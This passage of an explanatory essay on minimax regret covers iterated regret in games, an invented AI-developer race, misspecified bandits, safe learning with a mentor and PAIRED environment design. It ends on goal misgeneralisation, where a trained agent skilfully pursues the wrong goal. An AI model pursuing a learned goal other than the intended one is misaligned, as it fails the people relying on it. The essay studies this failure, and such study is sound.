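They give each player a ranked series of beliefs. The main belief is that the other player might do anything. The player also believes, with some tiny probability *ε*, that the other player minimises regret, and, with probability *ε*², that the other player minimises regret and expects their opponent to do so too. These beliefs are lexicographic, which means that a later one matters only when the earlier ones leave a tie, as with letters when words are sorted in a dictionary.

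Under the main belief, the claims from 96 to 100 are tied. The belief that the other traveller minimises regret breaks the tie in favour of 97. The best reply to 97 is 96, but the player has already ruled out 96 before considering the belief that the other will claim exactly 97. Each later belief only breaks ties left by the earlier ones, so it cannot bring back a strategy that the main belief ruled out.

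This reverses the usual approach in game theory, which starts by assuming that everyone is rational, knows that everyone else is, and so on. In Bobbio's alternative, players rank the possible outcomes by how plausible they seem instead of deleting strategies. They repeatedly move the outcomes that fit rational play to the top. In the published version, *A Plausibility Model for Regret Games* (2017), the process ends with everyone believing that everyone is rational.

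Keeping the strategies lets players change their minds. Bobbio's example borrows Shakespeare's Benedick and Beatrice, who can each declare their love or mock the other. Each gets 2 if both declare their love and 1 if both mock. If only one declares it, that one gets 0 and the mocker gets 2. Regret minimisation leads both to mock. When friends convince each of them that the other is in love, they move to the better outcome, where both declare it.

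### If the others reason differently

Suppose the other traveller has never heard of regret minimisation and claims 95, 40 or a random number. A claim of 97 still has a regret of at most 3, because it survived the first round, which assumed only that the other claim would be between 2 and 100. The traveller who claims 97 loses only the second round's smaller guarantee of 2. The same holds in every game, because any strategy that survives the last round must also have survived the first.

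The Nash claim of 2 is much more fragile. It is the best reply to another claim of 2, but it has a regret of 97 if the other traveller claims 100. The guarantee for a claim of 97 limits regret but doesn't ensure a payoff, since that claim earns nothing against a traveller who claims 2.

Players can also trust each other's rationality too little. In one of Halpern and Pass's games, the first player gets 1 from choosing B and 0 from choosing A, whatever the second player does. The second player chooses between X and Y, with these payoffs:

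| Second player's choice | If the first chooses A | If the first chooses B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The first player has no reason to choose A. But the second player initially allows for any choice by the first player, and so deletes Y in the first round, the same round in which the first player deletes A. The second player ends up with 0 when Y would have given 1. Giving up 1 may be reasonable to avoid a possible loss of 100, but the second player does so however good the evidence is that the first player is sensible.

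### If the payoffs are wrong

The first round doesn't protect players who are wrong about their own payoffs. For example, a traveller might believe the penalty is 2 and claim 97, when the penalty is really 50. If the other traveller claims 96, the first gets 46 but would have got 145 by claiming 95. The regret is 99, not the maximum of 3 that would apply if the penalty were 2.

This regret of 99 is the largest that the earlier bound for inaccurate models allows. The larger penalty changes some payoffs by 48, so the true regret can exceed the modelled maximum of 3 by up to twice that, or 96. With a penalty of 50, even the best claim, 3, has a maximum regret of 96. The traveller's promise of a regret of at most 3 was therefore badly wrong, but the choice was only slightly worse than the best one by the standard of maximum regret.

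Mistakes about other players' payoffs matter less, because the first round doesn't use those payoffs. They affect only the prediction of which strategies the others will delete. A traveller who misjudges the other's penalty may choose the wrong claim from the tied range of 96 to 100, but will still have a regret of at most 3.

### If the list of strategies is too short

Halpern and Pass also allow players to start with prior beliefs that restrict what the others might do, rather than considering every possible strategy. If those beliefs leave only one possible strategy, minimising regret is the same as giving the best reply to it. A traveller who is certain that the other will ask for 2 also asks for 2 and calculates a regret of 0, but if the other asks for 100, the true regret is 97.

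The choice of list matters even more in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If they play only one round, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting has zero regret and both players defect.

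With ten rounds, a strategy must include a response to everything the other player might have done. A player who always defects has the most regret against an opponent who defects in the first round and then cooperates for the rest of the game only if the player cooperated in the first round. Always defecting earns 10 against this opponent, while cooperating once and then defecting earns 45, so the regret is 35.

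Opening with cooperation has a larger maximum regret. Its worst opponent defects in the first round, then cooperates to the end if the player opened by defecting and keeps defecting otherwise. Against this opponent, a player who opens with cooperation gets at most 9, while defecting throughout would have earned 46, so the regret is at least 37.

Since 35 is less than 37, the first round of deletion removes every strategy that opens with cooperation. Halpern and Pass show that it also removes any strategy that cooperates before the other player has. Both players therefore defect in all ten rounds and get 10 each instead of 30. They also always defect if the game never ends, although lasting cooperation can then be a Nash equilibrium if the players care enough about the future.

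The players always defect here because they guard against an opponent who rewards defection with cooperation. Halpern and Pass call such a strategy "extremely unreasonable". They also note that nobody could compare every strategy in practice. With ten rounds, each player has 2<sup>1023</sup> strategies.

They suggest that players might consider only opponents who play tit for tat for some number of rounds and then defect permanently. Tit for tat means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. With ten rounds there are eleven such plans, including switching to defection immediately or never. If both players consider only these plans, always defecting has a maximum regret of 18, while switching after eight rounds, after nine rounds or never has a maximum regret of 3. Repeating the deletion leaves only the plan of switching after eight rounds, and the players get 26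 each.

This looks much more like how people behave, but regret is guaranteed to be at most 3 only if the opponent uses one of the eleven plans. Against someone who always cooperates, switching after eight rounds earns 34, while defecting throughout would have earned 50, so the regret is 16. Against the strange opponent who rewards early defection, the regret is 37.

So a long list leads the players to defect because of an opponent they will probably never meet, while a short list gives them a guarantee that can fail against an unusual opponent. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they need a better account of how to choose the short list. Without one, someone could justify either cooperation or defection by choosing the list that supports it.

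### Bad results when everybody follows the rule

Players can do badly even if they haven't misjudged each other. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 1 each if both choose A and 10 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B loses 10.

Choosing A has a maximum regret of 10, because the other player might choose B. Choosing B has a maximum regret of 11, because the other player might choose A. Both players therefore choose A and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each.

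Game theorists call A the risk-dominant equilibrium, which roughly means that it is safer when each player is unsure about the other. But B has the higher expected payoff for any player who thinks the other is more than about 52% likely to choose it. The result also depends on a small difference in payoffs. If a player who chose B alone lost 8 instead of 10, B's maximum regret would be 9, and both players would choose B.

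Iteration can make coordination worse. In another of Halpern and Pass's games, each player picks a level from 1 to 20. If both pick level *k*, each gets 2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is over a million at level 20. If one player is exactly one level above the other, the higher player loses a large amount and the lower gets nothing. In all other cases, both get nothing. The first round eliminates level 20 because of the risk of being one level too high. Level 19 is then the riskiest level left, so the next round eliminates it, and this continues until only level 1 remains and both players get 2. Minimax regret without iteration would have ruled out only level 20.

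Players with different preferences may fail to coordinate at all. Suppose two companies are each choosing between standards A and B. If both choose A, the first company gains 2 and the second gains 0.5. If both choose B, each gains 1. If they choose different standards, neither gains anything. The first company minimises regret by choosing A and the second by choosing B, so both get nothing. Halpern and Pass concede that this is unfortunate, but think it may well happen when two players meet for the first time and have no way to coordinate.

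### Randomising

So far, each player has chosen a single strategy, called a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random between several pure ones. Randomising can lower maximum regret, as in the release example. Halpern and Pass prove that, in the first round, checking a mixed strategy against the others' pure strategies is enough to find its maximum regret.

Randomising helps very little in the Traveler's Dilemma. The best mixture, which puts most of its probability on high claims, lowers maximum regret from 3 to between 2.9 and 3. Randomising helps more when two firms compete on price. Suppose customers will buy 100 units from the cheaper firm at any whole-dollar price up to $200, split their purchases if the prices are equal, and the goods cost nothing to make. In a Nash equilibrium, both firms charge the same price, which is at most $2. The best single prices, $100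 and $101, have a maximum regret of $9,900, and a second round of regret minimisation leaves only $100. Choosing at random among $80, $100, $120, $140 and $160, with equal probability, reduces the maximum regret to $8,200.

A smaller maximum regret doesn't necessarily mean a better result. In the game with regrets of 10 and 11, each player minimises maximum regret by choosing B with probability 10/21, which lowers it to about 5.2. But if both players do this, they often choose differently, and each has an expected payoff of only 1/21. If both had always chosen A, each would have got 1.

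The experimental evidence gives no clear reason to prefer one version. In a game that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested, two players each choose a side of a coin. The first player gets 320 if both choose heads, 80 if both choose tails and 40 if they choose differently. The second player gets 80 if they choose differently and 40 if they choose the same side.

| | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses tails |
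|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96% | 86% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 87.5% |
| Iterated regret, pure strategies | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated regret, mixed strategies | 87.5% | 50% |

Pure strategies give roughly the right answer for both players, mixed strategies only for the first, and the Nash equilibrium only for the second.

The economists Ludovic Renou and Karl Schlag developed a different approach at about the same time, in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*. As Halpern and Pass describe it, Renou and Schlag look for combinations of strategies in which each player minimises maximum regret over all the strategies close to those the others are using, without iterating. This allows a player to have a fairly good idea of what the others will do without being certain. If only the others' exact strategies counted as close, the result would be a Nash equilibrium, and if every strategy did,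 it would be ordinary minimax regret.

Halpern and Pass also measure regret differently from Renou and Schlag when the other player randomises. They compare a choice with the best single reply to the whole mixture, whereas Renou and Schlag compare it with the best reply to whatever the other player actually did, and then average. Suppose an opponent goes left at least half the time. Option A beats option B by 10 if the opponent goes left, and loses to it by 25 if the opponent goes right. On Halpern and Pass's measure, the maximum regrets are 7.5 for A and 10 for B, so A is better. On Renou and Schlag's measure, they are 12.5 for A and 10 for B, so B is better. The two measures give the same maximum regret if the player has no prior beliefs about the opponent.

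### Games too large to write down

A game with many moves has too many strategies to list in a table. *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs* (Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin, 2010) represents such a game as a network of positions. Each position belongs to one of two players, who chooses the next move, and each move has a cost for both. Each player wants to reach a target at the lowest total cost, and never reaching it has infinite cost. In the paper's short version of the Centipede Game, the players' costs are 1 and 3 under iterated regret minimisation and 5 and 7 in the Nash equilibrium.

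Filiot and colleagues show that working backwards from the end of a game like this, finding the best move at each position, does not work for minimising regret. In one example, a plan has a maximum regret of 3, the smallest possible for the whole game. Its regret from a later position onwards is also 3, but a different move there would have a regret of only 1. A player who reconsidered at that position would abandon the plan, much like the investor who planned to sell a falling stock and then kept it. The calculation has to keep track of the alternatives the player passed up earlier.

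Filiot and colleagues solve this by carrying that information forward through the network. When the network is a tree, so that no two routes lead to the same position, the time for the full iterated procedure grows with the square of the tree's size. If routes can meet or loop, their method requires every move to have a positive cost, and it can be extremely slow.

They also prove that a player's maximum regret is finite only if the player can guarantee reaching the target whatever the other player does. Otherwise every strategy has infinite maximum regret, so the rule ranks a reckless plan and a careful one equally. A company that cannot rule out disaster on its own would be in this position if it gave disaster an infinite cost.

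### Two developers deciding whether to slow down

In this illustration, two AI developers each decide whether to slow down for more safety work or to race ahead. Halpern and Pass do not discuss AI companies. The payoffs below are invented and are the same for both developers.

| Situation | Both slow | Slow alone | Race alone | Both race | Maximum regret of slowing | Maximum regret of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
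| Slowing helps only if both do it | 10 | −10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| The same, with some protection for slowing alone | 10 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Racing always pays | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A race would be disastrous for both | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first situation, both developers would prefer to slow down together, but under minimax regret they race. Modest protection for a developer that slows down alone, perhaps a government contract, is enough to change this. When racing is always the better choice for each developer, they race whatever they believe about each other. When a race would be disastrous for both, they slow down, because being overtaken is less bad than taking part in the disaster.

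The developers therefore need to know which situation they are in. If they think slowing helps only when both do it, but a race would actually be disastrous, both race and get 0, the worst payoff in the last row. This can happen even if each developer is right about how the other reasons.

A developer that misjudges only its rival's reasoning is safer. In the first situation, racing has a regret of at most 10 whether the rival is minimising regret, imitating others or acting on impulse. But this figure covers only the developer's own payoffs, so it leaves out any harm to the public that the developer doesn't count.

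If the developers face the third situation again every few months, what they do depends on which rival strategies they consider, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If they consider every conceivable strategy, they race each time. If each considers only rivals who respond to restraint with restraint up to some point, they hold back until close to the end. A government that wanted them to slow down could publish each developer's past conduct, which would give them a better reason to consider only such rivals.

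The developers might also do better with another option. Suppose that in the first situation each developer can promise to slow down if the other does, and can check whether the other has slowed down. The promise has a payoff of 10 against a rival that slows down or makes the same promise, and a payoff of 1, the same as racing, against a rival that races. The promise then has no regret, so both developers make it and slow down. If they cannot check on each other, a developer that keeps its promise may slow down alone and get a payoff of −10.

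## What happens to agents that learn with a wrong model?

A learning agent often fails to discover that its model is wrong, even after acting many times, because it uses the model to choose its actions and sees results only for the actions it takes.

### What counts as learning

Cumulative regret, the agent's total shortfall against a stated benchmark, usually keeps growing for as long as the agent acts. It is called sublinear if it grows more slowly than in proportion to *T*, the number of rounds. For example, regret of 10√*T* is 100 after 100 rounds, 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the average falls from 1 per round to 0.1 and then 0.01. Theorists count sublinear regret as learning because the agent eventually does about as well per round as the benchmark. If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the average shortfall does not shrink, however long the agent practises.

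Much of the theory concerns bandit problems. There are *N* options with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1, and in each round the agent picks one option and sees only a noisy reward from it. With no other information, the best achievable worst-case regret over *T* rounds is about √(*NT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is large when there are a million options, so designers usually add a model. In a linear bandit, *d* numbers called features describe each option, and the average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent can then learn about other options from the one it tries, and the regret is about *d*√*T* however many options there are. With a million options and 100 features, this is a tenth of the regret without the model.

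### A small error that never goes away

That saving depends on the model being right. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any method with regret of about *d*√*T* whenever the linear model holds must have regret proportional to *T* in some problem where the model is wrong about a single option. To keep regret that low when the model holds, a method must rarely try options that look poor. In a problem with about √*T* options, it therefore tries at least one only a handful of times. If that option is actually the best, everything else the method observes is still the same, so it keeps neglecting the option.

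One proposed repair is to test the model first. The agent samples *d* + 1 options, fits the weights to *d* of them and checks the prediction for the last. If the prediction is wrong, the agent ignores the features and accepts regret of about √(*NT*). This works when the errors are spread over most of the options, but the test will almost certainly miss an error in one option out of a million.

The single error in that proof can be large. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied errors that are small everywhere, so that some linear model is within *e* of the true average reward for every option. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their method has regret of at most

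$$d\sqrt{T} + e\sqrt{d}\,T$$

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, and its average per round shrinks to zero. The second is a loss of about *e*√*d* in every round, however long the agent learns. With *e* = 0.01 and *d* = 100, that is 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

The earlier bound for models that are nearly right implies that an agent that knew the best-fitting weights would lose at most 2*e*, or 0.02, a round. The factor of √*d* arises because the agent has to infer the weights from the options it has tried and then apply them to options it hasn't, which can magnify the error.

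Some of this loss is unavoidable, but only under certain conditions. Lattimore and colleagues imagine that every option pays nothing except one, which pays a little. With enough features, the descriptions of the options can be so nearly unrelated to each other that a linear model fits all the rewards to within *e*, yet trying the worthless options reveals nothing about where the good one is. The agent has to search for it. They prove that for some sets of features, no method can guarantee a regret below

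$$e\,\min\!\left(T,\ \frac{N-1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\ln N}}$$

With 20,001 options and the same *e*, *d* and *T*, this comes to about 112, much less than the rough figure of 1,000. It would be about 1,120 with 10,000 features, but only about 1.5 with 100 features and 201 options, because the agent could soon try every option and stop relying on the model. The permanent loss is therefore a problem for agents that have at least as many options as rounds, which probably includes any agent that writes text or code.

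Lattimore and colleagues also show that an agent may need far more tests if it seeks more accuracy than the model can support. Suppose there is no noise, *e* is 0.01 and *d* is 100. By testing about 630 well-chosen options, an agent can always find one within about 0.3 of the best, however many options there are. To be sure of finding one within just over 0.01, it may need about 118,000 tests.

The same model might do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. If the test cases come from the same source as the training data, its average squared error settles at around *e*², with no factor of *d*. But an agent must find the best option, and the model may be wrong about that option in particular. Low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that an agent will choose well.

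Standard methods can do much worse than *e*√*d* if the available options change over time. Lattimore and colleagues give an example where LinUCB, a popular method that picks the option with the highest plausible reward, fails. With *e* = 0.01 again, the agent is offered only options with tiny rewards during the first half of the rounds. The best linear model puts these rewards at 0.005 and −0.005, but the true values are −0.005 and 0.005. Both errors are within *e*, but they make the agent infer weights with the wrong signs. In the second half, each round offers a choice between nothing and an option worth 0.5. The agent estimates that option at −0.5 and, if the first half was long enough to make it confident, always chooses nothing. It loses 50 times *e* in each of those rounds. A modified rule that adds an allowance for model error avoids this, but the designer has to know *e*.

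*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its method runs several learners, each prepared for a different amount of error, and gradually relies more on those that earn more. The agent cannot estimate *e* directly because that would require knowing the true rewards. The regret has the same two terms as before, but *e* is now an average over the rounds that occur (the square root of the mean squared error, using the available option with the largest error in each round). If the model is wrong by 0.1 in one round out of a hundred and exact in the rest, this average is 0.01. Foster and colleagues call the second term the "price of misspecification".

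The bound still has this form. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lists papers showing that the bound is the best possible in various settings. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends it to agents whose situation in each round depends on the one before.

Misspecification does little damage when one option is clearly the best. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) compares *e* with the gap between the best option and the next best. Total regret can stop growing if *e* is below roughly the gap divided by √*d*. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, the best option would have to be ahead by about 0.1 to meet this condition. When *e* is above that threshold, regret can grow in proportion to *T* until there have been about as many rounds as there are options.

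Knowing the size of the error matters more when the agent must certify which options are good. According to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), an agent that knows its model is wrong, but does not know a limit on the error, gains nothing from using the model. This is compatible with the result of Foster and colleagues, because their agent never has to say how good its choices are, and its guarantee weakens as the unknown error grows.

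### Learning with sets of probabilities

All these bounds require a model that is roughly right about every option. No agent can hold an exact model of the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent itself. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others, so they propose models that describe some things precisely and leave others open.

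In their framework, a model *M* assigns to each action *a* a set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over what might happen. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and may base its pick on everything the agent has done so far. Unlike the neighbourhoods used to widen a model, these sets need not surround a best guess. The agent's regret is its shortfall from the best reward that the model guarantees:

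$$T\,\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[r]\ -\ \text{expected total reward}$$

Here *r* is the reward in one round and *E<sub>μ</sub>* is its average under the distribution *μ*. The benchmark is the maximin value of the model, so an agent that keeps this regret low is not following minimax regret in the sense used in the release example.

The approach belongs to a research programme that Kosoy and Appel call infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one a Bayesian agent holds, and judges each plan by its expected result under the distribution that is worst for that plan.

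Suppose a self-driving car chooses between a motorway and a back road every day. In its model, the motorway gives an average reward of at least 0.6 whatever other drivers do, and the back road gives anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The guaranteed value is therefore 0.6. If the back road in fact gives 0.9 every day, the car can still take the motorway for ever and have no regret relative to that value. If the motorway averages exactly 0.6, the car misses out on an average of 0.3 a day. The benchmark's main limitation is that an agent can meet it without taking advantage of an environment that is better than the worst case.

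How much the car gives up depends on which other models are on its list, because several can be true at once. If the list also contains a model in which the back road gives at least 0.85, that model is also true and guarantees 0.85. The car must then discover the back road to have low regret against every true model. Appel and Kosoy point out that a successful agent must do about as well as the best guarantee of any true model on its list.

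This makes misspecification easier to avoid, since the designer needs only one true statement about the world, not a full description. Although a model in which anything can happen is always true, it guarantees nothing useful. Making the model more informative strengthens the guarantee but also makes the model more likely to be false. If a new kind of traffic jam can cut the motorway's reward to 0.1 and every model on the list rules that out, the car has no guarantee.

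The agent in Appel and Kosoy's method learns which models are true by running something like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with some money, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it contradicts the model. The agent sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The forecasts therefore cannot keep contradicting a true model for long, because its bettor would win steadily and end up with more money than exists. An additional bettor wins when the forecasts are too optimistic. Without that bettor, the agent could keep forecasting 0.9 for an action that always gives 0.8, since both numbers fit a true model in which the action gives at least 0.7.

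The resulting regret grows with √*T*, as in ordinary bandit problems. For a linear version that Kosoy had studied earlier, Appel and Kosoy reduce the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions in the space of models from quadratic to linear. The bound also contains two geometric quantities that have no counterpart in the ordinary theory and can make it large. Appel and Kosoy do not offer an efficient way to compute the agent's choices.

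### Why not use the best plan in hindsight?

Researchers who study agents in hostile environments more often compare the agent with the best single plan in hindsight. This standard sounds more demanding, and it can be impossible to meet for agents that take many steps in each round.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example in which an opponent tosses a coin *H* times in every round, and the agent sees all the tosses but the last and guesses that one. No strategy can be right more than half the time on average. But when *H* is large, most sequences of earlier tosses occur only once, so somebody who knows the results can write a plan that lists the correct guess after each sequence. Regret against the best such plan is at least *T*/4 unless the number of rounds, *T*, is at least 2<sup>*H*−2</sup>, which is about a million for 22 tosses. Even an agent that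 plays optimally has high regret, because it is compared with a plan chosen after the results are known.

The problem also arises when there is something real to learn. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider an agent that plays *K* episodes of *H* steps each against an opponent whose moves it cannot see. They construct a game like a combination lock. The agent earns a reward only if it makes the right choice at every step, and the opponent's hidden moves scramble what it sees along the way, so it finds out nothing until the end. This is as hard as a bandit problem with 2<sup>*H*</sup> options, and regret against the best plan in hindsight is at least of the order of

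$$\min\left(\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\right)$$

With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and each extra step doubles that number. Regret grows in proportion to *K* until the agent has played roughly as many episodes as there are combinations.

Tian and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the minimax value of the game, the average reward it could guarantee against any opponent. Their regret bound grows as *K*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *K* is the number of episodes, and an ordinary computer can run their method. Appel and Kosoy improve the rate to *K*<sup>1/2</sup> for a closely related problem. Ignoring constants, this makes the bound ten times smaller after a million episodes.

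In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player can guarantee a value of 0. Against an opponent who always plays rock, an agent that picks moves at random has no regret relative to this benchmark, though it could have won every game with paper. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger benchmark, which takes the worst case only over the strategies the opponent has actually used. Against constant rock, this benchmark is 1 per game. The paper achieves the square-root rate for it against any opponent. Appel and Kosoy allow a harder opponent, who can respond to the agent's actual move, but their benchmark is correspondingly weaker. In rock-paper-scissors such an opponent would always win, so the guaranteed value would be −1.

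Liu and colleagues' method keeps a list of every candidate prediction of future losses. With ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, the list could have up to about 10<sup>40</sup> entries. The results of Liu and colleagues and of Appel and Kosoy establish what an agent could learn from its experience, but no practical method yet achieves the square-root rate in these games.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

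In the cases so far, a bad choice has reduced the agent's reward for at most one round or one episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a bad choice can't be undone. An agent must press one of two buttons, without any indication of which one leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and which leads to 0. If the agent always presses the first button, its regret over *T* rounds is about *T* in one of the two possible worlds. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is about *T*/2 in both. No method has a smaller worst-case expected regret, but this regret still grows in proportion to *T*, so no method can count as learning here.

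Nearly all guarantees of sublinear regret avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover, for instance because the designer resets it regularly or because every state is reachable from every other. Some researchers instead measure regret from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has pressed the wrong button then has no further regret, because every action now gives a reward of 0. Plaut and colleagues think this is the wrong standard for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

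Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that asymptotic optimality can be dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if, in each of them, it eventually acts as well as possible from its current position. Assuming that rewards in the real environment do not stay close to the maximum forever, they prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes something such an agent can no longer bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

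The proof works because such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has never carried out some long sequence of actions. Among the environments in which it must do well, one matches all its experience so far but gives almost perfect rewards after that sequence. Unless the agent is already receiving such rewards, it must try the sequence, and must keep trying it because the environment may change. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 of them is less than 1%.

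The theorem does not specify how soon this happens, and it applies to agents with the extreme aim of doing well in every possible environment. An agent that only aims to do well in environments it considers likely has no reason to try everything. Some agents also count as "incapacitated" without being harmed, such as a chess program that cannot destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would lose most of its other abilities too. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a guarantee for every possible environment as a safety feature, because an agent that has to do well in more environments has more reasons to experiment.

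### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It sometimes hands control to the mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee did better than several asymptotically optimal agents and its own rather weak mentor.

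An agent that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that results for agents without outside help rely on strong assumptions, such as that the agent knows a safe way to behave from the start, gets regular resets and can observe the safety costs.

Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar. At each step, the agent uses an ordinary learning method to pick a possible action, then looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor demonstrated that action. If one is close enough to the present situation, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and remembers it. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving the ordinary method. Regret is the difference between what the agent earns and what the mentor would have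 earned starting from the same place, so it includes any loss from ending up in a worse situation.

They first bound the extra irreversible damage that the agent does compared with the mentor over the whole period. If the extra chance of a ruinous mistake over a million steps is 1%, and each step pays at most 1, such mistakes cost at most 10,000 on average. A low enough chance of disaster therefore leads to sublinear regret even though the agent can never undo a disaster. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

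$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Since the power is below 1, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero. It can fall extremely slowly, though. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions *n* | Power of *T* | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 32,000 (3%) |
| 3 | 0.875 | 178,000 (18%) |
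| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 (53%) |

With ten dimensions, the share drops to 10% only after about 10<sup>22</sup> steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and that the method is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Earlier work had obtained similar guarantees only for a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor never does anything unsafe and sometimes takes the best action. Their own agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, so it may follow the mentor into a trap.

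The result also requires the mentor to be available at every step and to follow a rule from a known, fairly simple class. The agent must fully observe its situation. Either the situations must be somewhat spread out rather than concentrated on a few rare cases, or the class of rules must satisfy a stricter condition.

The most important assumption is that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Without the first part, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the other conditions hold. The agent needs a correct sense of what is unfamiliar, though not a complete model of the world, and building a reliable detector of unfamiliar situations is an open problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm is normally about as worrying as one of 3 mm, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm,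 an agent that compared spots only by size would treat the larger one as familiar and act without asking its mentor.

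## Does training an AI agent on minimax regret make it safer?

An agent can prepare for unfamiliar situations by practising in unusual ones before anyone relies on it, and minimax regret is one way to choose them. Choosing them this way can stop the agent from learning the wrong goal, but only if the training environments include the situations that matter and the reward is right in them.

### An adversary that picks the training environments

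In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Developers often train it in a simulator whose details they can vary, such as the walls of a maze and the position of the exit. Researchers call each setting of those details a level. An agent's return is the total reward it earns in a level.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed letting a program choose the levels an agent trains on, repeatedly picking new ones to suit the agent's current abilities. They call this unsupervised environment design, and they match three ways of choosing levels to three decision rules. Drawing levels at random, known as domain randomisation, treats them all as equally likely. Picking the levels where the agent earns least is maximin, and picking those where it falls furthest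 short of the best policy is minimax regret.

A maximin adversary can keep the agent's return at zero by walling off the maze's exit, and the agent then learns nothing. Such a maze has zero regret because no agent could have done better, so a program that searches for high regret gains nothing by picking it.

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same levels. It measures regret as the antagonist's return minus the return of the first agent, the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference, and the protagonist is trained to reduce it. If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

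Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together make the best reply to it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible. For example, suppose that every success earns 90 to 100, every failure earns 0 to 10, and some policy succeeds in every solvable level. The regret of that policy is never above 10, so the regret of a minimax regret policy is never above 10 either. Failing in a solvable level would give a regret of at least 80, so a minimax regret policy cannot fail in one.

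PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at an unfamiliar labyrinth and 18% of attempts at an unfamiliar maze. Agents trained with maximin succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never solved either. PAIRED agents did best but still failed most attempts at both.

### How an agent can learn the wrong goal

An agent can also be skilled but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. The mouse may learn to run to the corner. It will do very well in training, but when the cheese is somewhere else, it will still navigate skilfully to the corner and miss the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Training that only makes the agent more skilled could make the results worse.

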